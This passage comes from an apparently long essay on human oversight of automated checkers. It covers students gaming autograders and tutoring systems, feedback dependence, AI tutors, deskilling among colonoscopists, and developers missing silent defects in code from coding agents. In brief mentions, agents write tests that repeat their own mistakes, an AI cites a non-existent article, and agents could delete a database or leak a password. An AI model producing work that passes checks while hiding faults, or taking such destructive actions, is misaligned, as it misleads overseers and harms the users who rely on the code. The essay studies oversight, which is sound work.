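Other teachers have penalized extra attempts instead of drops. In a computer architecture course at the University of Illinois, students could at first make one full-credit submission every 12 hours. The next term, they had two full-credit submissions, and later ones earned less. In *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, Butler and Herman (2023) found that the share of correct first submissions rose significantly in 7 of the 16 assignment parts they compared. In one part it rose from 53% to 76%. This suggests that students checked their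 work more carefully before submitting it, although the comparison was again between different groups of students in successive terms, and the second group could also earn a bonus for finishing early. At the start of the term, two-thirds of students said they preferred the 12-hour wait, often because it would give them more attempts at full credit.

Limiting access to the grader need not lower most students' marks. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compared two years of a large course. In the first year, students could get automated feedback only at two dates before the final deadline. In the second, they got it immediately, but each submission after the first two for a task added a 10% penalty, up to 70%. The mean project mark was 86.8% in the first year and 88.7% in the second. The projects differed,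 and the pandemic disrupted the second year, so the comparison is rough.

The students most likely to need feedback were also likely to miss it. In the first year, among students who had failed the first half of the course, those who submitted by one of the early dates averaged about 70% on the project, while those who first submitted for the final deadline averaged 40%. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between students who start early and those who don't, but it is still a reason to be careful with rules that make weak students afraid to submit.

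### Clicking through to the answer

Students found ways around teaching software long before they had modern autograders. Baker, in *Gaming the System*, a look back at research on the problem, traces the first report to 1973, when students worked at teletypes. Much of the later evidence comes from intelligent tutoring systems, which set problems, check each step of an answer and offer hints. The hints usually progress from general advice to the answer itself.

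Designers adopted these levels partly because students had overused a button that gave the answer at once. In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) reported that students got round the levels by quickly and repeatedly asking for help until the tutor gave the answer. According to Baker, Aleven and Koedinger were the first to link this behaviour to how much students learned.

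Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied a wider range of such behaviour in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), and named it gaming the system. Students who game the system get right answers and move on by exploiting the way the software responds, without thinking about the material. They might click through the hints, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepts a number.

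The researchers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during two lessons on scatterplots, graphs that show how two quantities vary together. An observer looked at each student in turn for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before the lesson so that dramatic behaviour wouldn't attract extra attention. The observer watched from the corner of an eye while seeming to look at someone else, to avoid putting students on their guard. Several rapid wrong answers or requests for help within the 20 seconds counted as gaming. Over 563 observations, about eight per student, students spent 3% of their time gaming, and 24% of them did it at least once.

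Students who gamed more scored lower on a test after the lessons (correlation −0.38), even after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge and general achievement. Students spent about 11% of their time chatting, far more than they spent gaming, but chatting had a weaker relationship with test scores, which could easily have been chance.

The eight students who gamed most knew very little at the start, so the fairest comparison is with the 24 students who knew equally little and whom nobody saw gaming. The heavy gamers averaged 44% on the final test, and the comparison group averaged 68%. With only eight heavy gamers, this large gap could still be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

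Eight short glances also miss a lot of gaming. If the glances were independent, a student who gamed a tenth of the time would have a 43% chance of never being caught. Some of the 24 comparison students therefore probably gamed too, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Gaming may have kept students from learning, or students may have gamed the steps they were already failing to learn. Boredom seems an unlikely reason for gaming, because heavy gamers were off task about as often as students who were never seen gaming (15% and 14% of the time). Baker and colleagues suggest that some students cared more about finishing than learning, or that some had decided they couldn't do the hard steps and avoided them. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The right remedy depends on the explanation, because a student who has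 given up on hard steps needs help with them, and making the tutor harder to game would only remove a way past them.

Because watching classrooms is slow, researchers have also tried to detect gaming with software. Baker, Corbett and colleagues used machine learning in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* to build a detector that could work with different lessons and groups of students. Such a detector is itself a checker, and students could learn to satisfy it, perhaps by waiting a few seconds before each click. The classroom study had already warned that redesigning tutors to block gaming might start an arms race.

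Education Week (2011) reports two trials of a program that commented on how students used hints and encouraged them to think more before asking for another. In the three-week trial, students without the program clicked straight through to the answer 70% of the times they used help, compared with 48% for students with it. In the four-month trial, the figures were 60% and 45%. Students with the program also spent longer on each hint. Baker says that when a teacher asks a student to stop gaming, the student usually starts again as soon as the teacher walks away.

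However, going straight to the last hint can be a sensible way to learn, because a student who reads the answer and then works out why it is right is using the problem as a worked example. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing in a tutor's logs to identify students who seemed to be doing this, and found that the behaviour correlated highly with learning gains. A tutor that counted every use of the final hint as gaming would therefore penalise some students who were learning from it.

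### Students who read the feedback

Many students don't pay attention to autograder feedback, though the complaint that they rely too much on autograders assumes they do. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (Zhang, Burte and colleagues, 2025) followed 199 students in an introductory Python course at five American community colleges. The system put the feedback for each submission on a separate web page, so the researchers could tell when students opened it. Students made 66 submissions each on average, and never opened 28% of the feedback pages.

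The researchers then looked at submissions that scored below full marks and that students followed with another attempt. The next score was higher 38.5% of the time when the student had opened the feedback, and 33.8% of the time when they had not. If the feedback caused the difference, students gained about one extra improvement for every 21 times they looked. But students chose whether to look, and those who did may have been more careful. Project scores also correlated slightly more strongly with the hours students spent (0.34) than with the number of times they checked the feedback (0.27).

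This study measures success by the grader's own score, which does not show whether a student repaired the cause of a failure or only its symptom. The catering student's fourth submission would count as a success. The study therefore gives some evidence that reading the feedback helps students satisfy the grader, but little evidence about whether they understand their mistakes any better. Even after looking at the feedback, students made no improvement in more than three-fifths of their attempts.

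A classroom study that Zhang and colleagues cite is more directly relevant to the worry about dependence, because it examined students' ability to test programs as well as write them. Students who received immediate feedback from an autograder still learned to test independently and gained confidence, but Zhang and colleagues note that they did no better on later tests or assignments. Frequent use of a grader therefore doesn't necessarily prevent students from learning to test, though the study doesn't show that it improves their understanding either.

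### What different kinds of feedback leave to work out

A grader can return more than a score, and the extra information changes what the student has to do. The table shows four kinds of feedback the catering student might have received on the first submission, which rounded down.

| Feedback | What the student still has to work out | An easy way to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Score: "0 out of 4" | Which inputs fail, what the answers should be, and why the program gets them wrong | Try different kinds of rounding |
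| Name of the failed test: "Last table partly full" | An input of this kind, its right answer, and why the program gets it wrong | Change the rounding until this test passes |
| Gap: "10 guests: expected 2, got 1" | Why the program gives 1 | Add 1 |
| Hint: "Where do the leftover guests sit?" | How to write the repair in code | Ask for a more specific hint, if there is one |

In this example, showing the gap makes the wrong repair very tempting. Every answer is exactly one table short, so a student who sees all four gaps can skip the second and third submissions and go straight to the faulty program that passes. The hint reveals more of the reasoning but points to the real cause, so the amount of help is a poor guide to whether feedback encourages understanding.

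When researchers compared these kinds of feedback, though, students who saw the gap did well. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (*Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, 2019) randomly assigned 46 students to three lab sessions, each with a different kind of feedback. The table gives their average marks out of 100 on three assignments.

| Feedback | First assignment | Second assignment | Third assignment |
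|---|---|---|---|
| What each test checked and whether it failed | 70 | 64 | 80 |
| The same, plus the expected and actual results | 95 | 86 | 84 |
| The same, plus the results and a hint | 95 | 94 | 92 |

Students who saw only which tests had failed did significantly worse than the others. They also submitted more often, especially in the last few days before a deadline. The hints made no significant difference to marks or submissions, perhaps because they covered only the five most common mistakes for each test. Frankford and colleagues describe a study of 76 students with a very similar design, in which the students who saw only which tests had failed also did worst.

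Hao and colleagues argue that frequent submission may be a sign of bad feedback rather than bad students. Someone who knows that a test has failed but can't tell why can do little except change something and try again. Anyone who saw only the first group's submission counts might have accused them of gaming and recommended a limit on attempts, which would have left them with even less help. Under the earlier decision rule, better feedback makes investigating easier, whereas a penalty makes guessing less attractive.

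Still, the marks in this experiment came from the same assignments as the feedback, so higher marks could mean that students found the cause of a failure or that they fitted the program to the tests. Seeing the expected results makes both easier. Frankford and colleagues mention a large randomised study of another kind of feedback, which helped beginners correct compilation errors faster in lab sessions but did not improve their exam results.

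Frankford and colleagues had independent instructors write additional tests for the final programs, to guard against students fitting their code to the tests they had seen. More than 200 students at two Austrian universities did three exercises, one with only the compiler's messages, one with unit tests and one with hints from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early AI model. The students rated the unit tests as the most helpful, but did significantly better with the AI's hints. Each exercise had a different kind of feedback, so some of the difference may come from the exercises themselves, although the researchers had tried to make them equally hard.

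Giving students less detail can also help if it sends them to a better source. Before the penalty experiment, the grader in the British Columbia software engineering course listed every failed test by name. *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments* (Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad, 2020) describes students who tried to "debug their solutions into existence" from these lists, and who argued on the class forum about what a test's name meant instead of reading the project's specification. The teachers replaced the list with the number of tests passed for each of 14 project features, such as three out of four.

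Grades hardly changed from the previous term, with the median one point higher and the mean one point lower. Forum posts fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per student, and students stopped asking for hints about particular tests. That last change is weak evidence of better habits, because they could no longer see which tests they had failed. A survey provides better evidence, since 146 of the 237 students who gave a usable account of what they did after a bad result said they looked at their own tests, and 87 said they wrote new ones. Zamprogno and colleagues have no matching survey from the previous term, so some of these students might have done the same with the old lists.

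Experience with a second-year course suggests that students' behavior depends more on the kind of feedback they get than on any change in their habits. After a multiple-choice quiz, students received a list of topics to work on instead of their marked answers, and could retake the quiz until they passed. They started asking general questions, such as how two kinds of error differ, where they might once have asked why they had got a question wrong. Only about five of more than 600 came to see their original quiz. But the teachers still returned midterm exams in the usual way, and after those the same students came to the teachers' offices to argue about individual marks.

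## Whether constant feedback weakens the ability to find faults unaided

An overseer sometimes has to manage without the checker, because somebody has switched it off or because it doesn't test for the kind of fault in front of them. How well they manage depends partly on how months of working with the checker have affected their own ability to find faults.

Feedback dependence means doing well with feedback and worse once it stops. Almost everyone does worse without a useful tool, so a drop in performance is weak evidence that the tool has reduced their ability to find faults unaided. A better test is to remove the tool and compare people who had it with similar people who never did. If both groups find the same number of faults, the tool has done no lasting harm, even if the first group's performance fell sharply when they lost it.

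### What a test without the checker can show

Suppose a company hides 20 faults in some code and asks its reviewers to find them unaided before it introduces an automated checker. A year later, it tests them twice with new faults and the checker turned off. In the first test, it slips the faults into an ordinary day's work. In the second, it gives the reviewers plenty of time and a bonus for every fault they find. The table gives invented results for three reviewers.

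| Reviewer | Faults found before the checker | A year later, on an ordinary day | A year later, with time and a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran who has lost the skill | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Veteran who has stopped looking | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Beginner who never gained the skill | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On an ordinary day the two veterans look the same, although one can no longer find the faults and the other still can but leaves them to the checker. The beginner's score hasn't changed, so the harm isn't visible until the company tests another beginner who spent the year without a checker and now finds 12 faults.

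*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) calls the loss of an existing skill deskilling and the failure to develop one never-skilling. A third possibility is mis-skilling, in which clinicians absorb an AI system's errors into their own reasoning. The right remedy depends on the problem. Practice might restore a lost skill, but a beginner needs teaching, and an experienced person who has stopped looking for faults needs a reason to start again.

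### The guidance hypothesis

The best-known theory of feedback dependence is the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in a 1984 review of how people learn physical skills. For example, a learner might toss beanbags at a target behind a curtain while an experimenter calls out how far each one landed from it. After hearing "20 centimetres too long", the learner can correct the next toss from the number alone, without noticing how the last one felt.

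A learner throws well in practice when the experimenter reports on every toss. Once the reports stop, the learner has only the feel of the throw to go by, and has had little practice in using it. Someone who heard a report after every third toss should throw less accurately during practice but more accurately in a later test without reports, because they had to judge the other two tosses themselves. Similarly, an overseer who runs a checker after every change might never learn to recognize a bad change by reading it.

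Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite reported support for the theory in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, and *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* cites evidence that too-frequent feedback harms performance on later tests. Other experiments don't fit the theory. Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) taught 20 volunteers a new arm movement using sounds as feedback, and titled their paper *More Feedback Is Better than Less*.

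The balance experiment in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Its four groups received feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of their attempts, and only the 67% group improved, both straight after practice and at a later test. The researchers count this as support for the guidance hypothesis because constant feedback did worse than reduced feedback. But the 33% group, which had to judge more attempts unaided, didn't improve either. Under the hypothesis, constant feedback should also at least help during practice, yet the 100% group showed no improvement straight afterwards.

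McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, combined the experiments and found no significant effect of reducing feedback at any stage. They also found no evidence that the effect changed between practice and later tests, although the theory's central claim is that it reverses. They note that textbooks teach the theory as a basic principle.

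The hypothesis could still be true, since the experiments varied a great deal and most seem to have had far too few participants to detect a realistic effect. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, even for the physical skills it was meant to explain. That is too little to predict that a programmer will lose the ability to find bugs because a linter comments on every line. In the classroom study mentioned earlier, students with an instant autograder still learned to test their own programs, which also counts against assuming that such a loss is automatic.

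### AI tutors in schools and universities

The experimenter behind the curtain reports an error and leaves the learner to correct it. An AI tutor can also supply the answer, so the learner gets less practice. Bastani and colleagues tested the difference in a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). After a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a guarded version of that chatbot. The guarded version had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the solutions and common mistakes. Everyone then took an exam without help.

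During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students with only books and notes, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the guarded tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

This is close to the ideal test, and the ordinary chatbot hurt students' performance on the exam. The guardrails prevented most of that harm, but the guarded tutor's large advantage in practice also disappeared on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked and that the guarded one more than doubled what students could do.

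Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports that the practice site Khan Academy produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, and that the gains were similar with and without an AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

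The Tennessee result is weak evidence about dependence, because the students seldom used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so they could decide when students used the tutor and what students did with its answers. That may explain why the tutor helped there, and university students with more freedom may have used theirs to avoid work. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the tutors and the teaching that the comparison groups received, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The stronger students in Sierra Leone gained most, so even a well-run tutor may not help all students equally.

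None of these scores directly measures whether students can find their own mistakes. A student might do well in an exam by knowing the methods and still be poor at noticing a wrong answer.

### Programmers who let AI write the code

Shen and Tamkin came closer to measuring this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew and that is used to run several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

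The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz most like an overseer's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they probably learned from failures that the other group avoided by using the assistant. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the result shows a failure to learn a new skill. The experiment did not test whether experienced programmers forget what they know. AI users who asked for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had the assistant write everything, though people chose how to use it and the groups were small.

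In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a program after an agent has written it. They randomly assigned computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, using either a coding agent or a restricted chatbot. The agent edited the students' files directly. The chatbot couldn't see their code and would give only short, general snippets, so students had to write the program themselves. Both ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The researchers analysed the work of 54 students.

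The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But when they answered 12 questions about their own program, mostly without seeing it, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot group, a difference researchers conventionally call large. Students who let the agent's changes through by typing their next request averaged 62% on the questions. Those who reviewed more carefully, accepting changes one file at a time, averaged 78%. That was still below the chatbot group's average, and these students had known more about web programming to begin with.

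Students with the agent were worse than students without it at recognising their code and at saying what parts of it were for. But the two groups did about equally well on questions about what would happen if somebody changed a line. Those questions come closest to testing whether someone understands a failure in the sense used here, because answering them requires a prediction. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how a program behaves without learning how it is written. If the second explanation is right, the agent's users lost some understanding of their code, but perhaps not the kind an overseer most needs.

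The students also had to extend their programs without the agent, by adding another way to win, colours for the players' symbols and a reset button. Both groups could use the restricted chatbot, so the test was not fully unaided. Students who had used the agent did slightly better than the others, although one would expect them to do worse if they understood less. However, they had started from more complete programs, which were easier to extend.

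When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of students' first programs, the advantage reversed, and the agent's users were worse at extending their programs. This fits the idea that a better starting point hid the harm of understanding less.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only a good programmer could write a nearly complete game with the restricted chatbot, whereas almost anyone could get one from the agent. Comparing students with equally good programs therefore tends to compare strong programmers from the chatbot group with average ones from the agent group. The researchers adjusted for this with a 12-question quiz on web programming, but such a short quiz can't measure everything that makes someone good at the task. In a simplified analysis that separated the two influences, they found no significant effect of the agent on the extension task, either overall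 or beyond the effects of the starting program and the student's comprehension.

A team that received these programs would have had reason to be pleased with the agent, because the games were better and the next set of changes went no worse. The problem would appear when the team met a fault that nobody could fix by building on what was already there.

### Doctors who search with and without AI

The people in these experiments were mostly learning something new. Researchers have studied colonoscopy for evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and searches for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can analyze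 the video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall can't be explained by their never having learned the skill.

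The drop in detection may not reflect lost skill either. The detection rate was 25.3% on days when the AI was on, and 24.0% across all days after the AI arrived. That overall rate is lower than before the AI arrived, even though more than half of the later examinations had AI help. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI could only partly make up for it. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

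A change in the patients may explain the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

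The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to separate doctors who had become worse at seeing adenomas from those who were searching less carefully. The doctors were still using the AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping. That fits a change of habit, though the experiment measured people while the AI was on.

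In another letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue for a more favourable explanation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They offer no data showing that the Polish doctors did this. They accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

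A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using AI entirely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of any kind, not only an adenoma, that measured at least 5 millimetres.

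| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but almost none of that gain remained afterward once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The Turkish students with the guarded tutor showed a similar pattern.

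The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and without a comparison group that never had AI, nobody can tell whether they should have improved in that time.

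Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may be temporary, appearing only while people alternate between working with AI and without it. A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors alternated between the two kinds of room for three years, and their detection rate without AI did not decline, though ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

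A steady detection rate might still hide a problem, because the rate is only a stand-in for preventing cancer. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in an equal number of examinations with it. They suggest that the AI may draw attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. *Reply to Henry and East* answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the difference was probably due to the patients. Either way, a doctor could raise the detection rate by finding more tiny growths without protecting patients any better.

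Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the evidence that clinicians lose skill as a "signal", meaning that it comes from one study or from designs that allow other explanations. That rating seems right, and perhaps generous, since the review's nine main studies include the Polish result but not the Norwegian or the Japanese one.

### Practice that disappears as checkers improve

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why one might expect such losses anyway. She wrote about the operators of largely automatic factories and power plants. Designers automate the work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skill by using it, and they get little practice if they only watch. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual has happened, so they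 require more skill than the routine work did.

People are also bad at watching. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

As work improves, overseers can get far less practice at finding the faults a checker misses. The checker in the earlier worked example catches 90% of faults. When 10% of the work is faulty, an overseer who reads everything the checker passes will meet a missed fault about once in 87 pieces. When only 1% is faulty, this drops to about once in 940. An overseer who reads 50 pieces a day would therefore see a missed fault roughly every two working days in the first case and about once a month in the second.

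Bainbridge also thought that early automation relied on overseers who had once done the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skill. *Ontological deskilling*, an account of the recent medical literature, similarly describes trainees losing the repetition and correction that would have built their skill. The Polish doctors, with nearly three decades of experience, belong to the generation that learned by hand. If Bainbridge was right, a study of such people could find no decline and still be a poor guide to their successors.

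Her argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size or speed, and the colonoscopy studies show how uncertain both are. It also applies less well to overseers who investigate flags, because tracing each flag to its cause gives them plenty of practice at explaining failures, though little at finding the ones the checker missed. Overseers who only make the flags disappear get no practice at either skill.

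### Choosing to leave it to the machine

People sometimes choose not to look for faults themselves, which can look like a lost ability to find them. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, gave 37 beginners optional access to a chatbot during an exercise it couldn't solve directly. Fourteen never used it. Most of the other 23 eventually asked it for a complete solution, and many got stuck submitting its wrong code and pasting the error back, much as others do with an autograder. Students who said they used such tools regularly were more likely to ask for a solution. Regular use may have made this a habit, or people who prefer to delegate may use these tools more.

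Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent even though they knew they were giving up some understanding of their programs. Those who had used it reported understanding their programs less well, and students' ratings of their own understanding broadly matched their scores. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite thinking this would be "detrimental in the long run", and another, in the chatbot group, asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it.

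The question was reasonable in that experiment, because the students were earning extra credit for a game that nobody would maintain, and they didn't know they would be asked about the code. Many people have likewise stopped doing long division by hand, and few are worse off. Since the students had no reason to learn how the code worked, their low scores on a surprise test are poor evidence that they couldn't have learned it.

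An overseer has less freedom to make the same choice. Someone who leaves division to a calculator needs only the answer, and the calculator is almost always right. The overseer is there partly to find the faults that the checker misses, and nobody looks for those if the overseer leaves the search to the checker. The choice may also become harder to reverse. A veteran who has stopped looking but still has the skill can start again at any time. After enough years without practice, the veteran may no longer find many faults, and would have no way of noticing the decline while the checker was on.

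## Accepting an agent's work because no check failed

An overseer who can find faults still needs a reason to look for them. A coding agent's work seldom provides one, because it looks finished and often comes with passing tests. The overseer also didn't write the code and may know little about it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students scored worse on questions about their programs when an agent had written the code.

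### From the request to the merge

Suppose a developer at a gym wants a function that combines overlapping classes in the same room into one block of time. The developer describes the function to a coding agent, which may first propose a plan. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which the user can edit and approve the whole plan before the agent starts work.

The agent then reads files, runs commands and edits the code. By default, Claude Code asked permission before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When the agent finishes, the developer sees the test results and a diff, which lists the changed lines. The developer can then ask for corrections or merge the change, making it part of the program.

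| Stage | What the developer could examine | What can replace reading |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Whether it says how to treat back-to-back classes | Nothing |
| Plan | How the agent will decide that two classes overlap | Nothing, though the developer can approve it unread |
| Permission prompts | Each command before it runs | A rule that always allows such commands, or an automated check |
| Change | The changed lines | Another AI system's review |
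| Test results | Which cases the tests cover | The word "passed" |
| Merge | Everything above | A row of passes |

Many developers now hand an agent a whole task and stay nearby in case of trouble. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how they then rely less on their own checking and more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots.

Evidence from the agent isn't independent, however. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely write tests before asking for code, so the agent often writes both. If it wrongly assumes that a class ending at 10 overlaps with one starting at 10, it can make the same mistake in the test, and the code will pass. The developer then has to check the tests as well as the code.

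### When the fault passes the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how people oversee agents, starting with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. The users checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been right before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards, as when one found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Users could also stay busy without evaluating anything, for example by repeatedly telling the agent that something hadn't worked and to fix it.

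The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom had intermediate skill in Python. Each participant used an agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's first versions was correct, one contained a silent defect, and one failed the automated checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

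In the gym's room function, one of the six tasks, the silent defect was that the code wrongly treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. It merged a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 into one block. The function gave the right answer on any example without back-to-back classes, and only 1 of the 12 participants who received this defect repaired it. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants repaired that.

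Overall, participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). This rate is a poor estimate of how often people catch faults in general, because it depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they repaired the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough.

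Dissanayake and colleagues also used recordings and logs to work out where each failed attempt had stopped.

| What the participant did | Tasks with the defect left in place |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |

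A generic check would suit almost any task, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant ran the tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In the billing task, testing a cancelled charge is a sensible and more specific check, but it produces no diagnostic evidence because the code handles cancellations correctly. Testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 does produce such evidence, because the balance should be 0 and the program gives 50. A participant could still misread the 50 as proof that the program had recorded the charge.

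In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. The difficult part was therefore deciding what to test, which requires some idea of how the particular function could go wrong. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but extra activity doesn't supply that idea.

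Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' previous experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with how many they repaired.

The researchers used smart glasses, a fitness watch and records of typing to test whether poor oversight can be spotted by watching people work. Participants went without typing for 43% of the time when they missed a defect and 62% when they repaired it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes when they repaired it instead of 5.8, but part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements weren't a reliable sign of success. Across all the tasks, participants fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute when they succeeded, but the 16 people who had one success and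 one failure did the opposite. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

After the first round, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they recognised it more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also heard about every fault they had missed, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that overseers hear about only one in ten.

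A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between them. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and success rates before and after a visible failure were about the same overall (39% and 40%), so this is only weak evidence that one good result can restore an overseer's trust.

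Some participants may have been right not to look harder. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes". Under the earlier decision rule, someone who bears none of the loss from a fault has little reason to search for it. A professional who would have to deal with angry gym members might do better. But half of the agent's first versions that passed the checks were faulty, and where faults are rarer, people hear of fewer misses and have less reason to stay suspicious.

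### Approving actions unread

An agent can delete a database or send a password to a stranger and still produce a flawless diff. Careful code review won't reveal this, so the overseer also has to judge the agent's actions.

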